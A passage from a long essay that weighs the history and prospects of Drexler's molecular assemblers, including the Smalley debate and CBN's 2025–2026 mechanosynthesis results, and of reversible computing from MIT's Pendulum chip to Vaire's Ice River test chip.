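Building a processor at two atoms per operation would take 2.5 billion operations. With one error per trillion operations, 99.75 percent of processors would be flawless. With one error per million, each processor would have about 2,500 faults, and designers would have to make it tolerate them.

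The factory needs the same kind of parts that it makes, so somebody has to build the first assembler by other means. Drexler and his colleagues proposed two ways to do this.

### Designed proteins and probe tips

Drexler described the protein route in a journal article in 1981. Cells build each protein from an exact sequence of amino acids, and the protein folds into a particular shape. He suggested that engineers could design new proteins as machine parts and join them into a device that holds reactive molecules in position. The device would make parts from stiffer materials, those parts would form a better device, and after several generations the machines would need neither protein nor water. Biologists at the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler argued that engineers had an easier task because they could choose only sequences that folded strongly into one shape.

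He was right about that, but the first step took decades. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed and made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. Nobody has taken the second step, which is to build a device from designed proteins that can make a stiff solid. One of the nearest equivalents is a synthetic molecule, reported by David Leigh's group in Manchester in 2013, in which a ring travels along a track, picks up amino acids in order and joins them into a short chain. Each bond takes about 12 hours, while the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, adds more than ten amino acids a second.

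The probe route starts from the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a fine metal tip less than a nanometre from a surface and measures the current that leaks across the gap. The current changes so steeply with distance that the microscope can detect single atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler at IBM used such a microscope to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell the company's name. However, the xenon atoms were only weakly held to the nickel, and a machine part needs strong chemical bonds. Freitas and Merkle proposed attaching specially designed molecules to the tip as tools, and in 2008 they published calculations for a set of nine tools that could build diamond and recharge one another.

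The microscope's tip held this route back. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) explains that experimenters often prepare a tip by touching it to the surface, which leaves a random arrangement of atoms at the end. A chemist who does not know that arrangement cannot predict what the tip will do, or repeat a result with the next one.

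### The debate with Smalley

Chemists raised most of the main objections to assemblers early on. *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel 1990) reported several from MIT. One was that a lone atom would stick to the robot arm, and removing it might take more energy than the machine had. Others were that no arm could bond to every kind of molecular fragment, and that the machine could not image its work because light with a short enough wavelength would be X-rays. Robert Silby pointed out that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like rigid machine parts. Rick Danheiser said that some of the structures Drexler had drawn for rod logic could not exist. Drexler replied in the same debate that his phrase "atom by atom" had been too simple. He said assemblers would position reactive fragments to within a tenth of a nanometre, and each reaction would add one or several atoms.

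Richard Smalley made the objections famous. He was a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule. He set out his case in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, which also carried Drexler's own account, *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001). Drexler and several colleagues replied later that year, and Drexler and Smalley exchanged open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003.

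Smalley called his first objection "fat fingers". Every atom near the site of a chemical reaction affects the result, so he reasoned that an assembler would need a finger to control each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and that many would not fit. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes work without such fingers. They hold the reacting molecules in suitable positions, and the bonds in each molecule keep its other atoms in place. Smalley accepted that fingers were unnecessary if the machine worked like an enzyme, which largely resolved this objection.

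The second was "sticky fingers", the problem that an atom bonded to the manipulator may not come off. Drexler proposed choosing the bonds so that releasing a fragment lowers the total energy. The drop required depends on the tolerable error rate. At thermal equilibrium, the higher-energy of two outcomes occurs about e^(−ΔE/kT) times as often as the other, where ΔE is the difference in energy. An error rate of one in a trillion at room temperature requires a difference of about 28 kT, or 0.7 electron-volts, a modest fraction of the strength of a typical carbon bond. Some combinations of tool, fragment and surface should meet this condition, so stickiness does not rule out assemblers in general. But a factory needs a suitable combination for every step of every product, and Drexler had not demonstrated any.

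Smalley also argued that a single assembler would be too slow. At a billion atoms a second, it would need 19 million years to join 6 × 10^23 atoms, enough for a few grams or tens of grams of material. Drexler's plan already addressed this by having assemblers copy themselves and work in parallel in huge numbers. The objection does not apply to a single processor of 5 billion atoms, which one assembler could build in five seconds at that rate.

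In the 2003 letters, Smalley used the comparison with enzymes to argue against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and a machine that needs water cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials that engineers use. Drexler replied that he had cited enzymes only to show that chemistry can work without fingers. His factories would contain no enzymes, only conveyors and positioning devices in a dry interior. The protein route therefore requires a difficult transition, because its first machines would work in water and later ones would have to work without it.

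Smalley's last argument was that moving two molecules together along a few directions does not control a reaction, because the atoms have to follow a path through a space with many dimensions. He thought only something like an enzyme could guide them along it. Drexler answered that positioning prevents most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart, and that standard theory predicts reliable operation at a million cycles a second for suitable reactants.

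Neither man proved his case. Smalley claimed that no assembler could work but gave no calculation covering every possible tool and reaction. Drexler had calculations for his claim that a wide enough set of reactions would work, but no experiments.

### Surface forces, thermal motion and water

Richard Jones, a British physicist who studies soft materials, makes a more moderate case. He agrees with Drexler that living cells prove a sophisticated nanotechnology is possible, but argues in *The slow road to digital matter*, on his blog Soft Machines, that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from them. Inside a cell, molecules jostle constantly, surfaces attract one another strongly, and water is so viscous on that scale that nothing coasts. Cells exploit these conditions by using parts that assemble themselves and molecules that change shape, methods that have no equivalent in conventional machinery.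 Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* similarly argues that designs borrowed from everyday engineering work less well as they shrink.

The argument is strong against free-swimming machines. A particle 100 nanometres across in room-temperature water drifts about 3 micrometres along each axis in a second, or 30 times its own width. The medical nanobots that Kurzweil expected to read out brains for uploading would have to work in those conditions. The argument is weaker against a processor, which would be dry inside, with rods stiff enough to limit thermal movement and surfaces chosen not to bond. Evolution had to start with what could grow in water, so the soft parts in cells do not show that stiff ones cannot work.

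Jones's objections apply with more force to making the machine. In 2005 he listed six practical challenges for molecular nanotechnology, and he sees little progress on them since. One is that small clusters of atoms may rearrange themselves into a shape the designer did not intend. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report this happening on silicon in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*. When they removed two atoms from neighbouring rows of the surface, the atoms left behind spontaneously formed a new pair between the rows, even at 4 kelvin. Designers therefore cannot assume that atoms will stay where the design puts them, though they may be able to allow for such changes, since simulations matched the new arrangement.

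Another of the six is how to bring raw materials from a dirty environment into a perfectly clean interior. Drexler's factory design includes a mechanism at the entrance that would sort the incoming molecules and turn them the right way round, but nobody has built one.

### The 2006 review

The 2003 law that established the United States' national nanotechnology programme required an independent study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could manufacture materials and devices. An earlier draft of the law had said "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term. The National Research Council, which advised the government on science, published the study in 2006 as part of a wider review of the programme.

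The committee accepted that theorists could calculate how the systems Drexler proposed might perform, and it did not find that physics ruled them out. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of a real system, or the best line of research. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations, link them to the abstract models and so guide the long-term vision.

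In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler calls these recommendations favourable and says they ran counter to the science politics of the time. They were favourable compared with Smalley's verdict, but the committee had declined to endorse the numbers that made the proposal attractive, including the speeds and energy figures the forecasters used. No large federal programme followed, although American agencies later funded smaller projects in tip-based fabrication.

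### Placing atoms, from 1989 to 2026

After Eigler's xenon letters, researchers learned to work with atoms held by strong bonds. In the 1990s they used a microscope's electric current to knock single hydrogen atoms off a hydrogen-coated silicon surface. Phosphorus compounds then react only at the bare spots, and this method has produced transistors containing a single phosphorus atom. In 2003 a group in Osaka used only the mechanical force of a microscope's tip to pull a silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. In 2008 related work produced the letters "Si" from about a dozen atoms at room temperature in roughly an hour and a half. Larger patterns are possible when the atoms are easier to move. A Dutch group stored a kilobyte in the positions of chlorine atoms on copper in 2016, but the pattern was a single layer.

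The closest approach to Drexler's mechanosynthesis comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose scientists include Merkle and Freitas. Barrera and colleagues at CBN solved the problem of the unknown tip by swapping the roles of the microscope's probe and the surface it scans. The workpiece is the flat end of a blunt silicon probe, and the tools are identical molecules standing on the silicon surface opposite. Each tool is a cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom at the top and three legs that bond to the silicon. Two more carbon atoms, capped with iodine, point upwards from the germanium. Because the molecule is narrower than the probe, it acts as the microscope's tip and produces an image of the workpiece.

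To place a pair of carbon atoms, the operators:

1. remove two hydrogen atoms from the workpiece, leaving two reactive silicon atoms;
2. move to one side and apply a voltage that knocks the iodine off the tool, which leaves its carbon pair reactive;
3. line up the tool with the site and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical force acts;
4. bring the two together, pushing 0.05 nanometres further on each attempt and taking an image after each one;
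5. stop when the image shows that the tool has changed. The carbon pair has bonded to the silicon, and its bond to the germanium has broken.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) repeated this to make an X of nine carbon pairs. They also added second pairs on top of existing ones, producing four-carbon chains that no one had reported before. The table gives the success rates from all three of the company's papers.

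| Operation | Successes | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 4 K |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 4 K |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 4 K |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 4 K |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 4 K |
| Remove one silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 4 K and 77 K |

The middle four rows are successive steps in building a pattern of eight carbon atoms. Multiplying their success rates gives a 70 percent chance of completing it without a mistake.

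These results answer part of Smalley's case. A single tool moving along one line controlled the reaction without a separate finger for each nearby atom, and it released its load. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) presents this as a way around the sticky-fingers problem and quotes Damian Allis, one of the chemists involved, who hopes it will end the controversy over feasibility.

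They also show why Smalley thought control would be hard. On bare silicon with no prepared sites, the same tool left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 trials, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Calculations did not predict which bond would break. They put the strengths of the carbon–germanium and carbon–silicon bonds within about 1 percent of each other, with the carbon–silicon bond slightly weaker, so the pair should have stayed on the tool, but at prepared sites it nearly always came off. Blue and colleagues removed silicon successfully 163 times in a row by changing the tool's germanium atom to carbon, which makes the tool hold its carbon pair more tightly, and by shortening its legs. That record is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost 2 percent.

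All three papers are preprints from a company that hopes to sell the technology and keeps the underlying data private. No outside group has yet repeated the work.

### How long one processor would take at this rate

The Osaka letters took about seven minutes per atom. Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for each of CBN's operations, which involve finding a fresh tool, activating it, lining it up and taking several images. The table compares a processor made this way with one made by Drexler's planned arm, assuming two atoms per operation for both.

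| | Laboratory method of 2026 | Drexler's planned arm |
|---|---|---|
| Time per operation | 10 minutes (assumed) | 1 microsecond |
| Errors per operation | 7 in 100 | 1 in 10^12 |
| Time for one processor | 48,000 years | 42 minutes |
| Errors in one processor | About 165 million | 0.0025 on average |

One probe would need to perform 80 operations a second to finish in a year. Many probes could share the work, but they would not all fit around a cube 400 nanometres wide. They would have to make separate blocks, and somebody would need a way to join the blocks with the same precision. The flat area at the end of CBN's probe is tens of nanometres across.

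Building a self-copying assembler first would not avoid the delay. The assembler Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* had about a billion atoms, and building it by the laboratory method would take about 9,500 years. A simpler first machine might need far fewer atoms, but no one has published a complete design for an assembler that existing tools could make.

The estimate also assumes that the method can make the right material. CBN has placed carbon pairs and short chains on silicon, but rod logic needs solid, three-dimensional blocks of diamond-like carbon with hydrogen on every outer surface. A practical factory would probably have to make them at room temperature.

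### Physics, tools, money and products

No known law of physics forbids mechanosynthesis, and the Ottawa experiments make it very hard to argue that all mechanosynthesis is impossible. But they do not show that a whole processor can be built, because a set of reactions that works for 18 atoms may fail at the corners, holes and sliding surfaces of a real machine.

A shortage of tools explains the delay better. Before 2025, experimenters could rarely tell which atoms were at the end of their probes, so they could not have followed Drexler's plan however much they believed in it. Canada's industry department, ISED, says in its call for proposals *Fabrication system for atom-scale quantum devices* that a lack of suitable instruments is still limiting work at the atomic scale.

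Drexler's supporters blame the direction of public funding. President Clinton announced the American nanotechnology programme in January 2000 and requested about $500 million for it. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* recounts how Clinton invoked the physicist Richard Feynman's idea of arranging atoms one by one. Most of the money then went to other kinds of nanotechnology. Jones finds this explanation unconvincing. He argues that young scientists build careers by proving Nobel laureates wrong, and that American disputes did not constrain other countries. If the technology were easy, he would expect China to have developed it by now.

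The Canadian company CBN offers partial evidence that hostile officials were not the main obstacle, because its team was well funded and led by believers but got no further than 18 atoms in nine years. In July 2019 the Canadian government put C$40 million into CBN (Government of Canada, *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). BetaKit reported a total of C$220 million for the project, most of it from the company's owner, a printer of banknotes and passports. CBN was then two years old, and its first paper on removing a hydrogen atom appeared six years later. Money clearly helped, and an earlier programme might have reached the same point in the 1990s or 2000s.

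Funding was scarce partly because the early stages produce almost nothing to sell. Silicon improved because each generation of chips earned the money to develop the next. A machine that places a hundred atoms a day can make neither a computer nor a gram of diamond. Better lasers and drug-delivery capsules could reach the market much sooner. Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* reports that CBN's owner hopes to hide microscopic markers in banknotes, detectable only with a special scanner, which gives it an unusual reason to be patient. Quantum devices are another possible early market, because some need only a few precisely placed atoms.

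Many researchers also found a more promising way to work with molecules. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, read *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and believed it, but had changed his mind by 2004. In reflections added to his online notebook in July 2026, he writes that molecular technology has kept improving along lines that are "wet, stochastic and dirty", even in work by people Drexler inspired. He does not think they chose this approach out of stupidity or conservatism. He still recommends the book, and believes that without its mechanical vision actual nanotechnology would have come later or not at all. The science writer Philip Ball is harsher, and in *Techno-pipe dreams* treats the nanotechnology boom as a warning against Silicon Valley's present promises.

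The best current defence of the programme combines the Ottawa results with progress in protein design. The 2006 committee had asked for experimental demonstrations, and there are now several. AI can design proteins to order, which Drexler believes has reopened the route he proposed in 1981. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) also calls the remaining problems solvable and looks to the human body for some of the answers. This is a good case for more research, but it gives no basis for predicting a date. Protein design has produced parts but no assembler, and the probe method would have to become hundreds of millions of times faster and tens of billions of times more accurate to match Drexler's arm.

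Some forecasters now expect advanced AI to close that gap. Jones doubts it, because AI could get around political obstacles but might not make a design work if its principles are wrong. If tools are the main obstacle, AI could help by proposing better molecules and running the microscopes continuously. Each new tool would still need hundreds of trials to measure its error rate. At ten minutes a trial, showing that a tool fails less than once in a million attempts would take one microscope more than 50 years.

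## Why reversible chips have not replaced ordinary ones

Ordinary chip factories can make reversible circuits from standard silicon transistors, without assemblers, and they made several MIT designs in the 1990s. Yet the processors on sale in 2026 still erase bits constantly. Engineers have known how to make reversible chips for about thirty years, but most have judged that the savings would not cover the costs.

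### The MIT processors

Thomas Knight's group at MIT built its chips in split-level charge recovery logic (SCRL), the style of reversible circuit that he and Saed Younis had devised. Younis first used it for an eight-bit multiplier. Vieri (1999), in *Reversible Computer Engineering and Architecture*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, describes four later chips:

- Tick was an eight-bit processor with reversible instructions but ordinary circuits, so its gates still erased bits.
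- Flattop was a grid of identical cells that imitated the billiard-ball computer of Fredkin and Toffoli.
- XRAM was a 64-bit memory.
- Pendulum was a 12-bit processor with 18 instructions and about 200,000 transistors, on a chip 6 millimetres by 8.

Flattop, XRAM and Pendulum used SCRL throughout, and Vieri called Pendulum the largest fully reversible system up to that time. In tests, XRAM worked perfectly. Pendulum's registers and adders worked, and it correctly ran a program of ten instructions in sequence, but an error in one part of the chip kept it from working fully.

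Pendulum used 2.0 milliwatts when its supply voltages changed 4 million times a second, or 0.5 milliwatts per megahertz. Vieri gave a figure of about 50 milliwatts per megahertz for mainstream microprocessors of the time. That comparison is weak evidence for reversible logic because the mainstream chips had many more transistors and did more work per cycle. AC-1, a low-power processor that recovered some of its energy without being fully reversible, used less than Pendulum, at 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts per megahertz.

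The measurement could not have shown any benefit from energy recovery because Pendulum's test board produced the changing supply voltages with a programmable chip and some resistors, which could not recover energy from the circuits for reuse. Vieri wrote that the thesis was "relatively unconcerned" with how much energy the processor used. The work was a real advance because it showed that designers can combine small reversible modules into a general-purpose processor, but it did not show whether such a processor would save energy.

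### Extra transistors

Vieri estimated that a large system in SCRL takes up about ten times the chip area of the same system in ordinary CMOS. The overhead is greater for memory. Writing to ordinary memory erases the old value, so XRAM returns the old value to the processor when it stores the new one. Each XRAM cell needs roughly 150 transistors, about 25 times as many as a standard six-transistor cell. At that rate, 32 kilobytes of fast memory would take 39 million transistors. Intel's Pentium III, launched in 1999, had that much of its fastest memory but only 9.5 million transistors in total.

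Pendulum's adder needs extra transistors to remove carries without erasing them. When a machine adds two numbers one digit at a time, it carries digits from right to left, and an ordinary adder discards the carries once it has the sum. In Pendulum, a second chain of circuits works back from left to right and uncomputes the carries one by one. Other circuits pass along the digits that are waiting their turn, and these took up more space than any other part of the arithmetic unit. Vieri thought that a better adder might need far fewer of them.

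The extra area also increases energy use. Larger circuits have longer wires, which hold more charge and have more resistance, so they lose some of the energy that reversible logic saves.

### Leakage and the best speed

A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, because a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier inside it. Slower adiabatic switching allows more time for this leakage.

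Suppose a device performs f operations per second. The loss in its resistance is proportional to f for each operation, and the loss from leakage is the leakage power P divided by f:

energy per operation = cf + P/f

Slowing down reduces cf and increases P/f. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at a speed of

f = √(P/c)

and the energy per operation is then 2√(cP). No other speed can do better.

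For chips with 0.18-micrometre features, *Introduction to Reversible Computing* estimates c at 0.003 electron-volts for every thousand operations per second, or 4.8 × 10^-25 joules for each operation per second. The table combines this estimate with an assumed leakage of 10 picowatts per device.

| Operations per second | Loss in resistance, in joules | Loss from leakage, in joules | Total, as a multiple of the Landauer limit |
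|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.8 × 10^-17 | 10^-19 | 17,000 |
| 4.6 million | 2.2 × 10^-18 | 2.2 × 10^-18 | 1,500 |
| 1 million | 4.8 × 10^-19 | 10^-17 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 × 10^-22 | 10^-14 | 3.5 million |

Each operation uses the least energy at 4.6 million operations per second, but that is still 1,500 times the Landauer limit. Leakage also changes the earlier result that 1997 silicon could in theory reach the Landauer limit by switching 80 times a second. At that speed, a transistor that leaked 10 picowatts would lose 1.3 × 10^-13 joules per switch, about four times what it would lose by switching abruptly.

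The floor is proportional to the square root of the leakage, so better transistors lower it only slowly. Reducing the leakage by a factor of 100 lowers both the floor and the best speed by a factor of ten. To bring the floor down to the Landauer limit in this example, engineers would have to reduce leakage by a factor of 2.3 million, and each device's best speed would then be about 3,000 operations per second.

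Designers can reduce leakage by raising the voltage at which a transistor turns on. At room temperature, every extra 60 millivolts cuts leakage by a factor of ten at most, so cutting it by a factor of 2.3 million would take at least 0.38 volts. The transistor then conducts less well unless the supply voltage also rises, and either change increases the energy lost to resistance. Raising the turn-on voltage also doesn't stop electrons from tunneling through the transistor's thin insulation.

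### The power clock

An ordinary chip runs on a steady voltage, but a reversible chip needs supply voltages that rise and fall in a precise order. The circuit that produces them, often called a power clock, has to take energy back as well as deliver it. Vieri described an efficient power clock as an unsolved problem and "a substantial stumbling block".

The usual approach is a resonator, in which energy swings back and forth as it does in a pendulum. Engineers describe a resonator by its quality factor, Q, which is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses in a cycle. A wire of capacitance C at voltage V stores CV²/2. If the wires hold all the stored energy at the peak of the swing, the resonator loses

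(2π/Q) × CV²/2 = πCV²/Q

An ordinary circuit loses CV² each time it charges and discharges a wire, so the resonator can reduce the loss by a factor of at most Q/π. Inductors built into ordinary chips often have a Q of only about 10, which allows a factor of about 3. A Q of 1,000 would allow about 320. *Introduction to Reversible Computing* mentions vibrating crystals in a vacuum with a Q of 10^14, but those crystals are isolated, while a chip's resonator would have to drive millions of wires.

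The shape of the wave causes more trouble. A simple resonator produces a smooth sine wave, but a reversible circuit needs its supply to stay flat for part of each cycle while other gates read the outputs. The power clock therefore has to combine several frequencies. Pendulum needed thirty supply signals with different timing, which took up thirty of its 180 pins. A retractile version would have needed half as many transistors but 73 power clocks.

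The data can also disturb the clock. If a calculation charges many wires in one cycle and few in the next, the load on the resonator changes and its timing drifts. Correcting an unpredictable drift uses energy, so designers have to build circuits whose load stays the same whatever the data.

### Speed and design tools

A slow chip can still do a lot of work if it has enough circuits working in parallel. To match an ordinary chip that runs at a billion cycles per second, a reversible system running at the best speed in the leakage example would need about 220 times as many devices. With Vieri's tenfold area penalty, it would need about 2,200 times as much silicon. Running the devices faster would reduce the silicon needed but give up much of the energy saving.

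Ordinary chips can also trade speed for energy savings without reversible logic. Halving the supply voltage reduces CV² to a quarter but slows the chip. A reversible design therefore has to save more energy than a deliberately slowed ordinary design, which is a harder test than beating a chip at full speed.

Engineers design ordinary chips with software that chooses the gates, arranges them and checks the result. The MIT group had no such software for reversible circuits. After settling on the instructions, the group spent about two person-years designing, simulating and laying out Pendulum, and it did all the layout by hand. The error found in testing came from joining two outputs that always carried the same value, which the group's own rules for connecting gates allowed. One output changed slightly later than the other, so the connection briefly formed a short circuit. A program that checked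 SCRL timing could have caught the mistake before fabrication. *Introduction to Reversible Computing* lists libraries of standard gates, languages for describing circuits and eventually new programming languages among the tools the field still needed in 2005.

### Why the industry had little reason to change

*Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI says initial tests show*, a *Fortune* article by Kahn (2025), reports that the energy needed for a given computation halved about every 1.6 years for decades as transistors shrank. At that rate, a reversible chip that took five years to develop would have had to use about a ninth as much energy as the chips on sale at the start of the project just to match those on sale at the end. Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Kahn that better efficiency "was coming for free" with smaller transistors.

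The Landauer limit was also too distant to concern product designers. In 2004 the smallest logic signals had an energy of about 10^4 kT, or 14,000 times the limit. An ordinary circuit needs signals of about 100 kT to be reliable, so signal energy could still fall by a factor of about 100. *Introduction to Reversible Computing* predicted that the industry would use up this margin by about 2015 and that the performance of individual devices in ordinary computers would then stop improving.

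Supply voltages have fallen only from about 1 volt to about 0.7, which halves the signal energy. They have not fallen further because at lower voltages transistors no longer turn off properly and leak current. If a very small transistor in a present-day chip has a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads, and one with a short wire attached has 1 femtofarad, then at 0.7 volts they store roughly 2.5 × 10^-17 and 2.5 × 10^-16 joules, or about 8,500 and 85,000 times the Landauer limit. Leakage has therefore held back ordinary chips long before they could approach that limit, and it is also one of the main obstacles to reversible chips.

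In *Reversible Logic for Supercomputing* (2005), DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, calculated how much room for improvement remained, using the example of a $100 million supercomputer that supplied 750 kilowatts to its processor chips. He started from the Landauer limit and reduced the figure at each step to allow for a practical requirement.

| What the calculation allows for | Upper limit on speed |
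|---|---|
| Landauer limit for each logic operation | 2 × 10^26 logic operations per second |
| 20,000 logic operations for each floating-point operation | 10^22 floating-point operations per second |
| A margin of 4 for imperfect devices | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Signals 100 times larger, to avoid errors from thermal noise | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| A general-purpose processor, which spends only about 1 percent of its power on arithmetic | 2 × 10^17 |

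His reference machine, Sandia's Red Storm, performed 4 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second. Ordinary chips could improve 5,000-fold before they reached even the lowest of these limits. Special hardware for one kind of calculation could gain up to another factor of 125, also without reversible logic. Companies that wanted faster machines therefore had cheaper and safer options to try before reversible chips.

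Every year, committees of experts updated a roadmap of the technologies that chip makers would need over the next dozen years or so. None of the possible successors to the transistor listed in its table used reversible logic. DeBenedictis himself added a row for quantum-dot cellular automata, proposed devices that represent bits by the arrangement of electrons in neighbouring cells. According to published calculations, they would use 10^-24 joules per operation in reversible mode, compared with the roadmap's 4 × 10^-18 for silicon. The roadmap's experts had cited the paper containing those calculations but had not used its figures. Their caution was reasonable, since DeBenedictis acknowledged that nobody had yet made and measured a device that beat the Landauer limit. In 2003, though, a workshop of industry and government representatives had named a demonstration of reversible logic as a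 suitable research goal.

DeBenedictis argued that only a very important problem that ordinary chips could never solve would justify the development cost. He chose climate simulation, which he expected to need 10^21 floating-point operations per second. His best design used quantum-dot cellular automata at 60 kelvin and reached about a third of that speed. It needed fast reversible devices because the climate software could not divide its work among enough slow ones. He concluded that a reversible supercomputer had "some chance" of solving the problem, but only if both the software and the device research changed direction.

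### Frank's projection for mid-century

Michael Frank made a much more optimistic forecast. He had taken Drexler's nanotechnology course as a first-year student at Stanford and later worked on the MIT chips. In *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering* (2003), he projected that reversible computers would become more cost-effective than ordinary ones in about ten years. By the 2050s, he expected them to do 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing for the same money, depending on the application.

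The forecast compared reversible machines with a $1,000 desktop computer that uses 100 watts and lasts three years. Running constantly, that computer uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity over its life, which costs $260 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A reversible computer that used no electricity could therefore cost only about 26 percent more before it became a worse buy. That limit is very hard to meet when a reversible chip needs ten times the area of an ordinary one.

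A thousandfold advantage requires devices so cheap that a buyer could afford vast numbers of them, leaving heat as the only limit on how many could run at once. Lower electricity bills could not produce an advantage that large. Frank hoped that the cost per device would keep falling even after devices stopped shrinking, but he had no detailed model of how this would happen. He also assumed that engineers would keep leakage small, and noted on his chart that otherwise all the curves would fall to zero. He thought that the best reversible devices might have to be larger than the smallest possible ones, because larger devices leak less.

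The crossover that Frank expected in about 2013 did not happen. The figures for the 2050s remain untested, but they depend on the same two assumptions about cost and leakage. In 2005 he called the advantage of reversible computing negligible at the time, but wrote that it could be "as much as 1,000×" by mid-century, which is the bottom of the range he gave two years earlier.

### Superconducting circuits

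By the time Frank wrote in 2003, experiments had confirmed that reversible logic works in superconducting circuits. In 2014 a group at Yokohama National University demonstrated a reversible superconducting gate, but used simulations to determine its energy use. In 2020 researchers at the same university reported a four-bit processor with more than 20,000 Josephson junctions. They estimated that its type of circuit would use about 80 times less energy than comparable silicon, even including refrigeration.

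The processor is adiabatic but not reversible. Its basic gate outputs the majority value of its three inputs, and the inputs cannot be recovered from the output alone. The estimated energy saving comes from gradual switching in a superconductor, so it is not evidence that avoiding erasure saves energy in a working computer.

### Vaire's test chips

The main commercial attempt is by Vaire Computing, a London company that Rodolfo Rosini, Hannah Earley and Andrew Sloss founded in 2021 and Frank later joined. Rosini told Kahn that he had expected large chip companies to have teams working on reversible computing already, but found none actively pursuing it. Vaire plans to make up for slow circuits by using many of them in parallel, as AI chips already do. Earlier designers had mostly tried to match general-purpose processors, which depend more on the speed of each step.

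In May 2025 Vaire announced an energy saving of 50 percent. Kahn explained that the figure came from a computer simulation of the resonator, and that nobody had yet tested the finished chip or independently confirmed the result. Anderson told Kahn that, in a convincing test, a chip with reversible circuits and a power clock that recovers energy would have to use less energy than a chip with ordinary circuits and an ordinary clock on the same computation.

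Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. It used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Pendulum had no resonant power supply on the chip itself. Frank told the magazine that Ice River was the first chip to combine one with reversible logic.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives more detailed figures from the company. The chip has 22-nanometre features and handles data at 500 megahertz. Its "energy-recovery factor" was 1.77 when it drove a set of capacitors and 1.41 when it drove an adder. If this factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy the chip used, the chip saved 44 percent with the capacitors and 29 percent with the adder. The adder figure agrees with the 30 percent in Science News.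 The smaller saving for the adder suggests that energy is harder to recover from real logic than from a simple load.

These results are stronger evidence than the simulation because they were measured on a real chip, but they are still the company's own figures. They would meet Anderson's standard only if the regular circuit in the comparison was a good ordinary adder. A comparison with a reversible adder that recovered no energy would hide the overhead of the extra transistors. Earley told eeNews Europe that the engineers had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized", using only adders and shift registers (chains of cells that pass bits along). She said a second chip would aim for competitive speed, power and area. At a conference in September 2025, Vaire presented Ice River's results as validating energy recovery "at the logic level", in the words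 of AI Infra Summit's *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025). That is a fair description of the adder, but the results do not extend to a complete processor.

A percentage energy saving in one circuit can be a much smaller percentage for the whole computer. Red Storm drew 2 megawatts, of which 750 kilowatts reached its processor chips. If reversible logic had saved 30 percent of the energy throughout those chips, the machine would have used about 11 percent less electricity. If it had saved 30 percent only in the arithmetic circuits, which took about 1 percent of the chips' power, the machine would have used about 0.1 percent less. The real savings would have been slightly larger, because the fans and power converters would also have used less energy. AI chips use a larger share of their power for arithmetic, which makes them better candidates for reversible logic, but they also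 spend energy on memory and on moving data.

Outside engineers were encouraging but cautious. DeBenedictis, who now runs a computing company, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it but still had a challenge ahead. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, called the result exciting but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. He pointed out that packing more circuits together to make up for their low speed raises the cost.

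The company's plans are far more ambitious than its results so far. According to FirstPrinciples, Vaire intends to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and theoretical estimates suggest that reversible chips could eventually be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. Vaire's website states a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years". By the formula for resonators, a factor of 1.77 requires a Q of at least 5.6, and a factor of 4,000 would require at least 12,600, even if the logic itself leaked nothing and had no resistance.

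## How computers reached brain-scale figures without these machines

Computers built from ordinary silicon chips passed both of Bostrom's figures for the brain, 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, within the periods he had forecast. They used no molecular parts or reversible logic. Engineers put more transistors on each chip and more chips in each machine, and the machines used a great deal of electricity.

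### When supercomputers passed 10^14 and 10^17

The standard record of supercomputer speeds is TOP500, a twice-yearly list. It ranks machines by how many 64-bit floating-point operations they perform per second on Linpack, a test in which they solve a huge set of linear equations.

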